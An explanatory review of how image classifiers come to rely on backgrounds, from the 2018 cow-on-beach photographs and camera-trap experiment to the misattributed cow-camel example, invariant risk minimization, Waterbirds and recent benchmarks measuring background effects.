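# Cows on the beach: image classifiers failing under unusual backgrounds

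## What did the 2018 paper show, and what was added later?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a label, such as "cow", to an image, usually with a confidence score. Developers train the model on many images that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. Nothing in the training indicates which part of an image the label refers to. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, grass also helps predict the label "cow", and the model can come to depend on it.

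Cows on a beach are the standard example of this problem. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial tagging service returned for each. Later authors usually retell the example with camels, which are not in the paper. Most of the paper describes an experiment with wildlife cameras, which gives much firmer evidence than the cow photographs and complicates the lesson people draw from them.

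### The three photographs

The service, ClarifAI, returns tags for an image, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For cows in a pasture, the top five tags were "cow", "pasture" and "grass" (0.99 each), and "no person" and "mammal" (0.98 each). For a cow by the sea, they were "no person" (0.99), "water" (0.98), and "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore" (0.97 each), with no animal among them. For another seaside photograph, they were "no person" (0.97), "mammal" (0.96), and "water", "beach" and "two" (0.94 each), with "cow" again missing.

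The background, or context, of an image is everything except the object to be named. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, grass is linked to the label "cow" because cows graze, but a cow without grass is still a cow. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, such as a move from pastures to beaches. On the usual reading of the figure, the tagger had learned the spurious correlation between grass and cows, and the shift exposed it.

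The figure fits that reading but cannot establish it. Its three pictures were chosen to make a point, and it shows only the top five tags for each. The tagger scores many labels at once instead of picking one, so "cow" may have come sixth in the beach picture with a confidence of 0.96, just below "seashore". Most of the tags shown are true of the scene. The training images belong to ClarifAI, and without them the share of cows on grass is only a plausible guess. Separate photographs can also differ in the animal's pose, its size in the frame and the light, so a cleaner test would move the same cow from one scene to the other.

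Beery and colleagues present the pictures only as anecdotal evidence that vision algorithms do not generalize well across datasets. They then argue for a dataset on which researchers could measure the failure.

### The camera-trap experiment

That dataset comes from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild and which take a picture when they detect heat or motion. They suit the question because each camera stays in one place, so its background changes little between images, and no photographer chooses the moment or framing. Beery and colleagues randomly picked 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, keeping to one region so that the plants and animals would be broadly similar. The dataset has 57,868 images in 15 animal classes, along with empty frames. Some classes are single species, such as coyotes, and others are groups, such as birds.

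They then split the data by location, calling camera sites that supplied training images cis-locations and the rest trans-locations. They used nine trans-locations for testing and one for validation, the checks during training that decide which version of a model to keep. The other ten sites supplied the training images, from even days of the month, and the cis test images, from odd days. Splitting at a single date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and wildlife between the two sets. This left 13,553 images for training, 15,827 for the cis test and 23,275 for the trans test.

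Beery and colleagues trained two versions of Inception-v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version learned from whole images and the other from images cropped to a box that crowd workers had drawn around the animal. The measure was top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's best guess is wrong. The results below exclude empty frames.

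| Input | Error at cis-locations | Error at trans-locations | Gap | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 140% |

On whole images, the error more than doubled at new sites, although the task and the region had not changed. The cameras take bursts of up to five frames. Even when a burst counted as correct if the model got any one frame right, the error on cropped images rose from 5.52% at familiar sites to 12.06% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. But each site has its own mix, so recognizing the site would help a model guess the animal during training.

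More images from the same training locations did little to improve accuracy at new ones. Beery and colleagues measured 80.6% accuracy on cropped images from new sites when they trained on a quarter of the available images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Varying the number of training locations between two and ten also made little difference, though they expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with far more than ten. They estimated that a class needed about 500 training examples to reach a given error at familiar sites and about 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted through widely scattered points.

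Performance fell less on detection, the task of finding an animal and drawing a box around it. Detection was measured by mean average precision, which runs to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the animals without raising false alarms. The score fell from about 77 at familiar sites to about 71 at new ones, or roughly 30% more error. When the detector could use its most confident frame from each burst, the gap shrank to less than one point. Moving to a new site therefore hurt performance much more in naming the animals than in finding them. This result is slightly at odds with the paper's caption for the beach photograph, which presents it as a failure of detection.

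### How much of the gap is scenery?

Cropping the images to the animal removes most of the scenery and halves the gap in error between familiar and new sites, from 22 points to 11. Cropping also lowers the error at familiar sites, and relative to that error the gap grows from 115% to 140%. This suggests that scenery is only part of the cause of the extra errors at new sites, since removing most of it would otherwise nearly close the gap.

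A small starting error inflates the relative increase. In the detection experiment, under the most generous scoring, one detector's score fell from about 95 to about 92, which is a 56% rise in error. The 11-point gap that remains after cropping is stronger evidence, because the classifier still made more than twice as many mistakes at unfamiliar sites with most of the background gone.

Removing the scenery cannot explain all of the improvement either. The network takes images 299 pixels square, so a distant animal becomes tiny when the whole frame is shrunk to fit, and cropping makes it larger. That helps at any site, and the error at familiar sites did fall from 19% to 8%. Some of the narrowing of the gap between familiar and new sites may therefore reflect an easier task.

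Beery and colleagues list other differences between camera sites: the plants and animals present, how often each species appears, man-made clutter, the weather, and the type and orientation of the camera. Two of the three sites they illustrate have infrared cameras and the third has a white flash, so the same species looks quite different at each. Animals may also stand closer or farther away, half behind a bush, or at an angle that is rare in the training data.

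In one of the paper's examples of failure on cropped images, the network labelled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames of a burst, with a mean confidence of 0.82. In another, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. Confusion between similar animals and an odd pose would account for these errors even if the background had no effect. However, a rectangular crop still includes some background around the animal, and the paper has no test that separates the effect of this background from that of the other differences.

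*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) describes networks that learned to recognize which camera had taken an image and inferred the label from that, without learning anything relevant to the task. This happened with five network designs. Networks trained on the left sides of images also did well on the right sides, which suggests that they relied on traces of the camera's processing, such as sharpening and compression, rather than on flaws at fixed spots on the sensor. Cropping an image would not remove such traces. The task was to identify manufacturers, not animals, so camera bias is only a possible explanation for the camera-trap gap.

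*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for detecting British mammals, raises the same concern, warning that such models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals. The 2018 test sets are also still in use, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

### Sheep before the cows

Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, described similar errors with sheep on the blog AI Weirdness on 2 March 2018, four months before the paper appeared. The magazine Nautilus reprinted the post on 6 March as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*.

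Shane found that Microsoft Azure's image service tagged sheep in photographs of green, treeless landscapes that had no sheep in them. Shane zoomed in on one of the images to check. The service also failed to recognize sheep in unusual contexts. It labeled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. Shane mostly used a different system, NeuralTalk2, for a related Twitter thread of examples, so the examples do not all come from a single model.

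A sheep tag on a picture of an empty field is stronger evidence that a classifier relies on the background than a missing cow tag is. Something in the landscape must have produced the sheep tag, whereas many things can make a model miss an animal. The sheep examples are still anecdotes, however. Shane was collecting funny mistakes and did not count how often the systems were right. She also had no access to Azure's training data, just as Beery and colleagues had none to ClarifAI's.

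### Where the camels came from

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added the camels in a motivating example for a new training method. It introduces the problem of classifying images of cows and camels with the words "As a thought experiment", and cites the 2018 paper at the end of that sentence. In the imagined dataset, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The trained network then fails on cows on sandy beaches, and its "bewildered" makers realize that it has been classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The paper's actual experiments used simulated variables and coloured digits.

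Within a year, other researchers were reporting the thought experiment as an experimental result. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) says that a network was trained in the 2018 paper to tell camels from cows, and that it failed on cows on sandy beaches. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats this and calls it a "commonly cited example". *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds that the network relied on the colour of the background. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also credits the example to the 2018 paper and reports the outcome of the training as a finding.

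Beery and colleagues put three photographs of cows through an outside company's image tagger and trained their own models on camera-trap images from the American Southwest. They did not train the cow-and-camel network attributed to them. The mix-up probably began because the citation comes directly after the words "cows and camels", in a paragraph that reads like a report of an experiment if the reader forgets its opening phrase.

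The cow-camel classifier is an invented example, so the bias in its training data and the cause of its failure are specified in advance. It has only two labels, so a model that goes by the sand has to answer "camel". With the ClarifAI pictures, the training data were out of reach, the tagger could choose among many labels, and "cow" was merely absent from the top five. Anyone who cites the cow-camel classifier as an observed result is therefore claiming that the cause was demonstrated, but the 2018 photographs do not demonstrate it.

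Some retellings are more careful. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) asks the reader to "consider" a model trained on camels and cows, although it still cites the 2018 paper for the confusion over cows on sand. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes only what a model "may" do and cites both earlier papers, but it changes the setting from a beach to a desert, where the model may label the cow a camel.

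*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the camels but also overstates the evidence. It fairly pairs two kinds of error, a missed cow on a beach and an empty hillside that a network might label as a herd of grazing sheep. But it also says that failure outside the usual grassy landscape reveals "grass" as the model's predictor for "cow". A model that depends on grass would be expected to miss a cow on a beach, but so would a model that treats sand and water as evidence against cows, or one that fails on unfamiliar poses. To single out grass, someone would have to show the tagger an empty pasture and get back "cow", as Shane did with sheep.

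## Why would training favour the pasture over the cow, and can this be changed?

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimization (ERM). They pool all the labelled images, score the model's error on each with a number called the loss, and adjust the model to minimize the average loss. Relying on grass lowers that average whenever grass helps predict the label.

### When the background is the better clue

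An invented example shows how a classifier can fail this way without any fault in the training. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, 95% of cows stand on grass, and 95% of camels stand on sand. The model also has a shape cue that indicates the right animal 90% of the time on either background.

Now the model meets a cow-shaped animal on sand. Of all cows, 5% × 90% = 4.5% fit that description. Of all camels, 95% × 10% = 9.5% do, because the shape cue is sometimes wrong and most camels are on sand. The probability of "cow" is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, and the best rule on the training data answers "camel". A more reliable shape cue reverses the answer:

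| Shape and background | Probability of "cow", shape cue 90% reliable | Probability of "cow", shape cue 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Cow shape on grass | 99% | 99.9% |
| Cow shape on sand | 32% | 84% |
| Camel shape on grass | 68% | 16% |
| Camel shape on sand | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With the weaker shape cue, the best rule follows the background in every row. It is right 95% of the time in training, compared with 90% for a rule that follows shape. But if every cow moved to the sand and every camel to the grass, the background rule would always be wrong, while the shape rule would still be right 90% of the time. The best rule in training changes to following shape once the shape cue is more reliable than the background, which in this example means right more than 95% of the time. Sharper images or a better network could therefore fix this kind of error without any change to the training method.

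### When shape would be enough

A clear view of a cow is nearly always enough to identify it, so weak shape cues cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the easiest useful feature first, and sometimes only that feature. A large patch of green is probably easier to learn than the outline of a cow, which changes with pose and distance.

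*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either part was enough to get every label right. After training, the researchers shuffled one part at a time among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, which showed that the networks had ignored the vehicles. In other experiments on artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the complex ones.

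Shah and colleagues give backgrounds as an example of a simple feature, but these experiments did not use backgrounds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had shown the effect on partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no rigorous general definition. It is easy to separate a digit from a truck, but much harder to say where "cow shape" ends in a photograph and how simple it is.

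In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether models would use the background even if shape were perfectly reliable and as simple as the background. They reduced the cow-camel problem to four points with two coordinates. One coordinate is shape, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the other is background, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most training examples are cows on grass or camels on sand, and a few are cows on sand or camels on grass.

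Nagarajan and colleagues first considered the max-margin classifier, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. For these four points, the boundary depends on shape alone. The number of examples at each point doesn't affect it, so even a very strong link between grass and cows makes no difference. Real classifiers do use the background, so this explanation must be incomplete, and they found two things missing from it.

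**Geometric skew.** Real cows differ from one another, so each group is a cloud of examples instead of a single point. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The max-margin solution has the smallest overall weights (the smallest norm) that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples takes larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

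Few images show cows on sand or camels on grass, so small shape weights are enough to fit them. Fitting all the animals by shape would take much larger weights, so the classifier can keep its weights smaller overall by using the background for the majority and shape for the exceptions. Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions by shape, divided by the norm needed to fit everything by shape. For a background feature of +1 or −1, the weight on the background lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.6, enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the classifier ignores the background.

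The same thing happened when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on non-image data to predict obesity from people's habits and measurements. They picked the training records so that use of public transport matched the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. The classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where the match held and 57.2% of those where it did not. When trained on the original records, which had almost no such link, it got every test case right.

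**Statistical skew** arises from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. At the start, every example has about the same loss and affects the weights about equally. If 95% of the animals are on their usual background, their combined effect outweighs that of the other 5%, and the weight on the background grows. Later steps could remove this weight, but they are small because the losses are small by then.

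For the four points, the equations of Nagarajan and colleagues show that the background weight shrinks slowly relative to the shape weight. With 95% of animals on their usual background, it is 37% of the shape weight after 100 units of training time, 18% after 10,000 and still 11% after a million. Such a classifier would label a cow on sand correctly, because shape has the larger weight, but its score would be lower than on grass. An unusually strong background signal or a faint shape could then cause an error.

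To test this in neural networks, they had to create a statistical skew without a geometric one. They made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, which the networks had to classify as 0–4 or 5–9. One copy had an artificial marker that agreed with the label, and the other had a marker that disagreed. Networks trained on this balanced set served as the control. For the skewed set, they repeated the agreeing images until there were ten for every disagreeing image. Repeating images adds no new points, so the geometry stayed the same.

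Networks trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the marker changed at test time. An experiment on CIFAR-10, with coloured lines as markers, gave the same result, but even the control networks there were somewhat sensitive to the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks. The experiments support the mechanism but do not show how much of any real background error it explains.

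Showing the model its few beach cows more often is only a partial remedy. It removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew in place, for the same reason that repetition did in the experiment.

### Invariant risk minimization

Pooling the training data also discards a clue that the background is unreliable. In the 2019 paper that introduced the cow-camel thought experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping the data in separate environments, each gathered under one set of conditions, such as one country. In their example, 80% of cows stand in green pastures in one environment and 90% in the other. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses this difference to discard the link between cows and grass, even though the link is strong in both environments.

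Suppose again that cows and camels are equally common and that camels are on sand as often as cows are on grass. A model that uses only the background should be 80% confident that an image with grass shows a cow in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single level of confidence is best in both. If it instead uses a shape cue that is right 90% of the time in every environment, it should always be 90% confident.

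The formal definition splits the model in two. A representation, written Φ, turns the image into features, and a classifier, w, turns the features into a prediction. The combination is an invariant predictor if the same w gives the lowest possible loss on those features in every environment. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training loss. This is hard to compute, because each candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. For a model with a single output, it chooses Φ to minimize

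Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

- Σₑ means adding up over the training environments e.
- Φ is now the entire model, from image to output score.
- Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e.
- w is a single number that multiplies the output. It stays at 1, and the slope shows whether the loss would fall if w were slightly larger or smaller.
- λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope counts. At λ = 0, only the ordinary training loss is left.

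If the two environments are the same size, a background-only model trained on the pooled data would give an 85% probability of a cow when the background is grass. That is too high for the first environment, where scaling the output down would help, and too low for the second, where scaling it up would help. Both slopes are therefore nonzero, so the penalty discourages using the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across training environments carries over to new ones if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of environments required grows with the size of the model, although two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include the neural networks that classify images.

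### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the approximation can fail even on a tiny problem. The slope only measures whether rescaling the output would help. Some predictors have zero slope in every environment but still use the unreliable feature, and IRMv1 may select one of them because its training loss is lower.

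Their example has two clues, which can stand for shape and background. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. Background does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. "Zero-slope IRM" in the table is the version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

| Method | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
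|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero-slope IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores the background, as intended, but the zero-slope version relies on it even more than ERM does. Adding training environments does not help if the background indicates the correct label more than 72% of the time in each. All three methods still predict the same labels in this example, so relying on the background harms only the confidence of their predictions. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

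With finite data, even a truly stable feature will look slightly different in two samples, so an exact test of invariance may reject everything useful. In a version of the example with small sampling errors, the only predictor left always outputs zero.

Three of the four people who wrote the original IRM paper also helped write *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), which simulates the cow-camel problem with numbers instead of photographs. The animals matched their usual background 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three environments, and the animal features were a hundred times smaller than the background features. The researchers shuffled the backgrounds at random in the test data. IRMv1 made errors on 42% to 50% of examples and ERM on 40% to 47%, while a model trained on shuffled backgrounds made almost none. The IRMv1 figures match what a rule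 based on the background alone would give.

Aubin and colleagues give two reasons. First, using such faint animal features takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Second, with enough background features, a model may fit every training example from the background alone. Its training loss is then near zero in every environment, so a penalty calculated from that loss can't detect the model's reliance on the background. IRMv1 came close to the ideal result on a different problem in the same set, but it failed on the example that had motivated it.

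*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the broadest comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, including the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. Each test used an environment absent from training. When they tuned every method on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On the camera-trap images, ERM scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

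Tuning explains part of the earlier optimism. On coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by 70.2% to 58.5% when the researchers chose settings by checking accuracy in the test environment. When they chose settings using only the training environments, as a developer who doesn't know what the new environment looks like must do, both scored about 52%. *ERM++* (2023) reported that even more careful tuning of ERM beat the recent methods on the same benchmark.

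Nagarajan and colleagues read the comparison as a sign that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement, not as a defence of ERM. Their reading seems right because all the methods did badly on new camera sites.

### Waterbirds and later remedies

Average accuracy can hide failures on unusual backgrounds because such backgrounds are rare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset built to expose these failures. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of an ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

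The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network trained with ERM averaged 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it had apparently memorized those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

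Sagawa and colleagues tried minimizing the loss of the worst group (group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO) instead of the average loss, as standard training (ERM) does. This does little once a network fits every training image, because no group has any loss left to reduce. They therefore also limited how closely the network could fit the data, by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. With the weight penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. The penalty made ERM worse because a network that cannot fit every image makes errors on the rare cases first.

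Group DRO requires a background label for every training image and some examples with unusual backgrounds. Those examples may be unrepresentative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the remedies it compared lost considerable worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

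A method from May 2026 works even when the task's training set has no exceptions. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from CLIP and SigLIP 2, models trained to match images with their captions. The part of such a model that handles images, the encoder, turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Zaazou and Thomas found that the list for an object in a scene is close to the sum of the list for the object alone and the list for the background alone. This makes it possible to separate the two by averaging:

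1. Paste one object onto many random backgrounds, run each picture through the original encoder and average the results. The object's contribution stays, while the backgrounds blend into much the same average for every object. The result is a target for that object, called an anchor.
2. Retrain the encoder so that the object gives a result close to its anchor on any background.

Developers can then use ERM to train a simple classifier on top of the new encoder. Zaazou and Thomas did this on a version of Waterbirds whose training images showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land.

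| Encoder | Worst-group accuracy, CLIP | Worst-group accuracy, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Retrained on the same pasted images with ordinary labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Retrained with anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The pasted images used for retraining came from the same bird and scenery collections as Waterbirds and put birds on random backgrounds. This gave them the variety that the Waterbirds training set lacked, and the middle row shows that this variety accounts for most of the gain. The anchors added another 16 to 20 points. The method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on natural photographs of birds, so the benefit is not limited to pasted images.

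To make the pasted images, someone has to cut the objects out of their original scenes. Fifty cut-out objects worked nearly as well as about 5,000, provided each appeared on enough backgrounds. Rough outlines reduced accuracy only slightly, but using rectangles around the birds lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The retrained encoder is also worse at recognizing backgrounds, which is a drawback if the same model has to describe the scene. The method cannot help when the misleading feature is part of the object itself, because the feature gets pasted along with the object.

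## How much do backgrounds still affect image models?

Researchers can measure how much a background matters by keeping the object, changing what surrounds it, and comparing a model's accuracy on the two versions. But editing also damages the picture. A cow with rough edges and the wrong lighting may be harder to recognize on any background, even a pasture.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and cut out the objects. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, and also onto one from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have the flaws of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, mostly reflects the background. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22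 points for five trained only on the nine classes.

The editing itself may lower accuracy by more than that. The ImageNet-trained networks lost 11 to 21 points when an object was moved from its original photograph to another background of the same class. Some of this loss may come from the change in scenery, as when a dog is moved from a sofa to a lawn. Even so, a test that compares edited images with untouched originals can make the background look more important than it is.

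### Animals in unusual places

Natural photographs avoid the editing problem. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife site iNaturalist, with backgrounds labelled by hand. The paper mainly tested CLIP models, which classify an image by comparing it with written labels, here the 1,000 ImageNet class names. One CLIP model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. Averaged over all the animals, accuracy fell by between 9 and 30 percentage points from the "easy" background to the "hard" one for the models in the main comparison. In a larger set of models, one had a drop of 6.6 points.

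Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds by their effect on accuracy, so these figures do not measure how much an unusual background typically lowers accuracy. They ran one CLIP model on the candidate backgrounds and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5%. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy one, and the background with the lowest became the hard one. The 30-point drop was measured on that same model.

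The choice of model also affects comparisons between types of model. On these photographs, models trained on ImageNet generally had smaller drops than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues then repeated the selection with ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and the comparison mostly reversed:

| Model | Drop on backgrounds chosen with CLIP ViT-B/32 | Drop on backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
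| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, filtered training data | 9.4 points | 11.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |

Each of the two models used to select backgrounds does much worse on the backgrounds selected with it. This suggests that the two kinds of training data teach different associations, and that neither kind of model is simply more robust.

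Comparisons among CLIP models are safer. With the same training data, the drop was 20.0 points for a small model (ViT-B/16) and 10.6 for the largest. Increasing the small model's training data fivefold had reduced its drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Training it on carefully filtered data reduced the drop to 16.1 points.

### Is the background really to blame?

As with the 2018 cow photographs, the easy and hard pictures may differ in more than their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) therefore examines which part of each image led to a wrong answer. The method groups similar patches, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the image's match with the predicted label weakens. If the influential patches lie mainly outside the object, the paper classifies the error as background-driven.

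A CLIP model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy CounterAnimal photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to reliance on the background. These appear to be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the share for confusion between similar species is 60.4%, which is higher than either error rate. If so, reliance on the background caused errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy between the two sets.

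This probably understates the role of the background. Suppose a model recognizes polar bears on snow partly because the snow rules out brown bears. On grass, without that cue, it relies on the animal's appearance and answers "brown bear". The method would classify this as confusion between similar species, because the evidence for the wrong label came from the animal, even though the answer changed because the snow was missing. Agarwal and colleagues show that CLIP correctly recognized a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water.

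Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* In both sets of photographs, they replaced everything around the animal with grey and cropped the image to the animal. For a larger CLIP model, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which may account for some of the improvement, as in the 2018 camera-trap experiment. The background therefore seems to explain up to about 40% of this gap, and the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons.

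Agarwal and colleagues found a larger effect in their dataset, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an AI image editor to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a desert and a living room. The CLIP model's average accuracy was 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

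There was no control for the editing, such as replacing one beach with another. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that editing could explain a substantial part of the drop, although they used a different technique. But the edited backgrounds did mislead the model in some cases. For example, it labelled a barn spider a "crab" when the spider was moved to a beach. Agarwal and colleagues classed 15.6% of the errors as background-driven, compared with 6.7% for CounterAnimal.

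The large drop on COVAR is compatible with the small shares on CounterAnimal. The drop reflects everything that changed when the images were edited, while the shares count only errors in which the background supplied the evidence for the wrong label.

COVAR also includes a real example similar to the imagined camel classifier. CLIP labeled images with desert backgrounds "Arabian camel" more often than anything else. However, the desert images included 50 real camels, and the paper does not report how many images of other objects CLIP labeled as camels.

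### From a slight mismatch to a large one

Tests with only two kinds of background cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually as the background becomes less suitable. For *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset to find out. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the holes and checked the results by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, making about 954,000 images.

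For each background, they ranked the classes by their semantic distance from the object that had originally been there. The measure comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each label. The classifier scores a label by comparing its vector with the features of the image. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the vectors for two labels, the distance between them is

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

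The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so labels whose vectors point in similar directions are close together. The labels for other birds are close to "hen", for example. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

This measures how differently classifiers treat two labels, not how strange a scene would look to a person. For example, a cow pasted onto a beach in place of an ox would count as a good match.

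All 35 models the researchers tested became less accurate as the distance increased. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 most distant ranks than for the 25 nearest, averaging 14.5 points lower. Part of this drop arose because some cut-out objects were harder to recognize than others and were spread unevenly across the distances. After the researchers adjusted for the object, the background, and the object's position and size, the average drop was 9.9 points. Further adjustments for visible edges around the objects made almost no difference.

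Every image in this comparison is a composite, so the 9.9-point difference is better evidence about backgrounds than COVAR's 23.78. Meaning alone still may not explain the difference, because an object can also clash with a scene in lighting or perspective, and the adjustments cannot fully remove such effects.

The test also risks circularity, since eight of the tested models helped to define the distances. But the average drop was still 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. It was 12.0 points, before adjustment, when the researchers derived the distances from three other networks that had learned their features without labels, although this required training a final layer on ImageNet labels.

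The result depends on measuring similarity with a classifier. When Bersch and colleagues instead measured distance by the wording of the labels or by their positions in WordNet, a database of word meanings, accuracy generally fell and then rose as distance increased. The study therefore does not show that stranger combinations always cause more errors. A more likely explanation is that a background that once contained a bird provides some evidence for birds in general, which makes any bird easier to recognize and a teapot harder.

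The trend is also an average over 260 backgrounds, and accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of them. These were more often human settings, such as rooms and roads, while the strongest declines were mostly in nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create narrower expectations about what belongs in them, but they have not tested this.

### Why models use the background at all

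Backgrounds contain information about objects. When Bersch and colleagues showed six representative models images with the objects removed, the models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels closest to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

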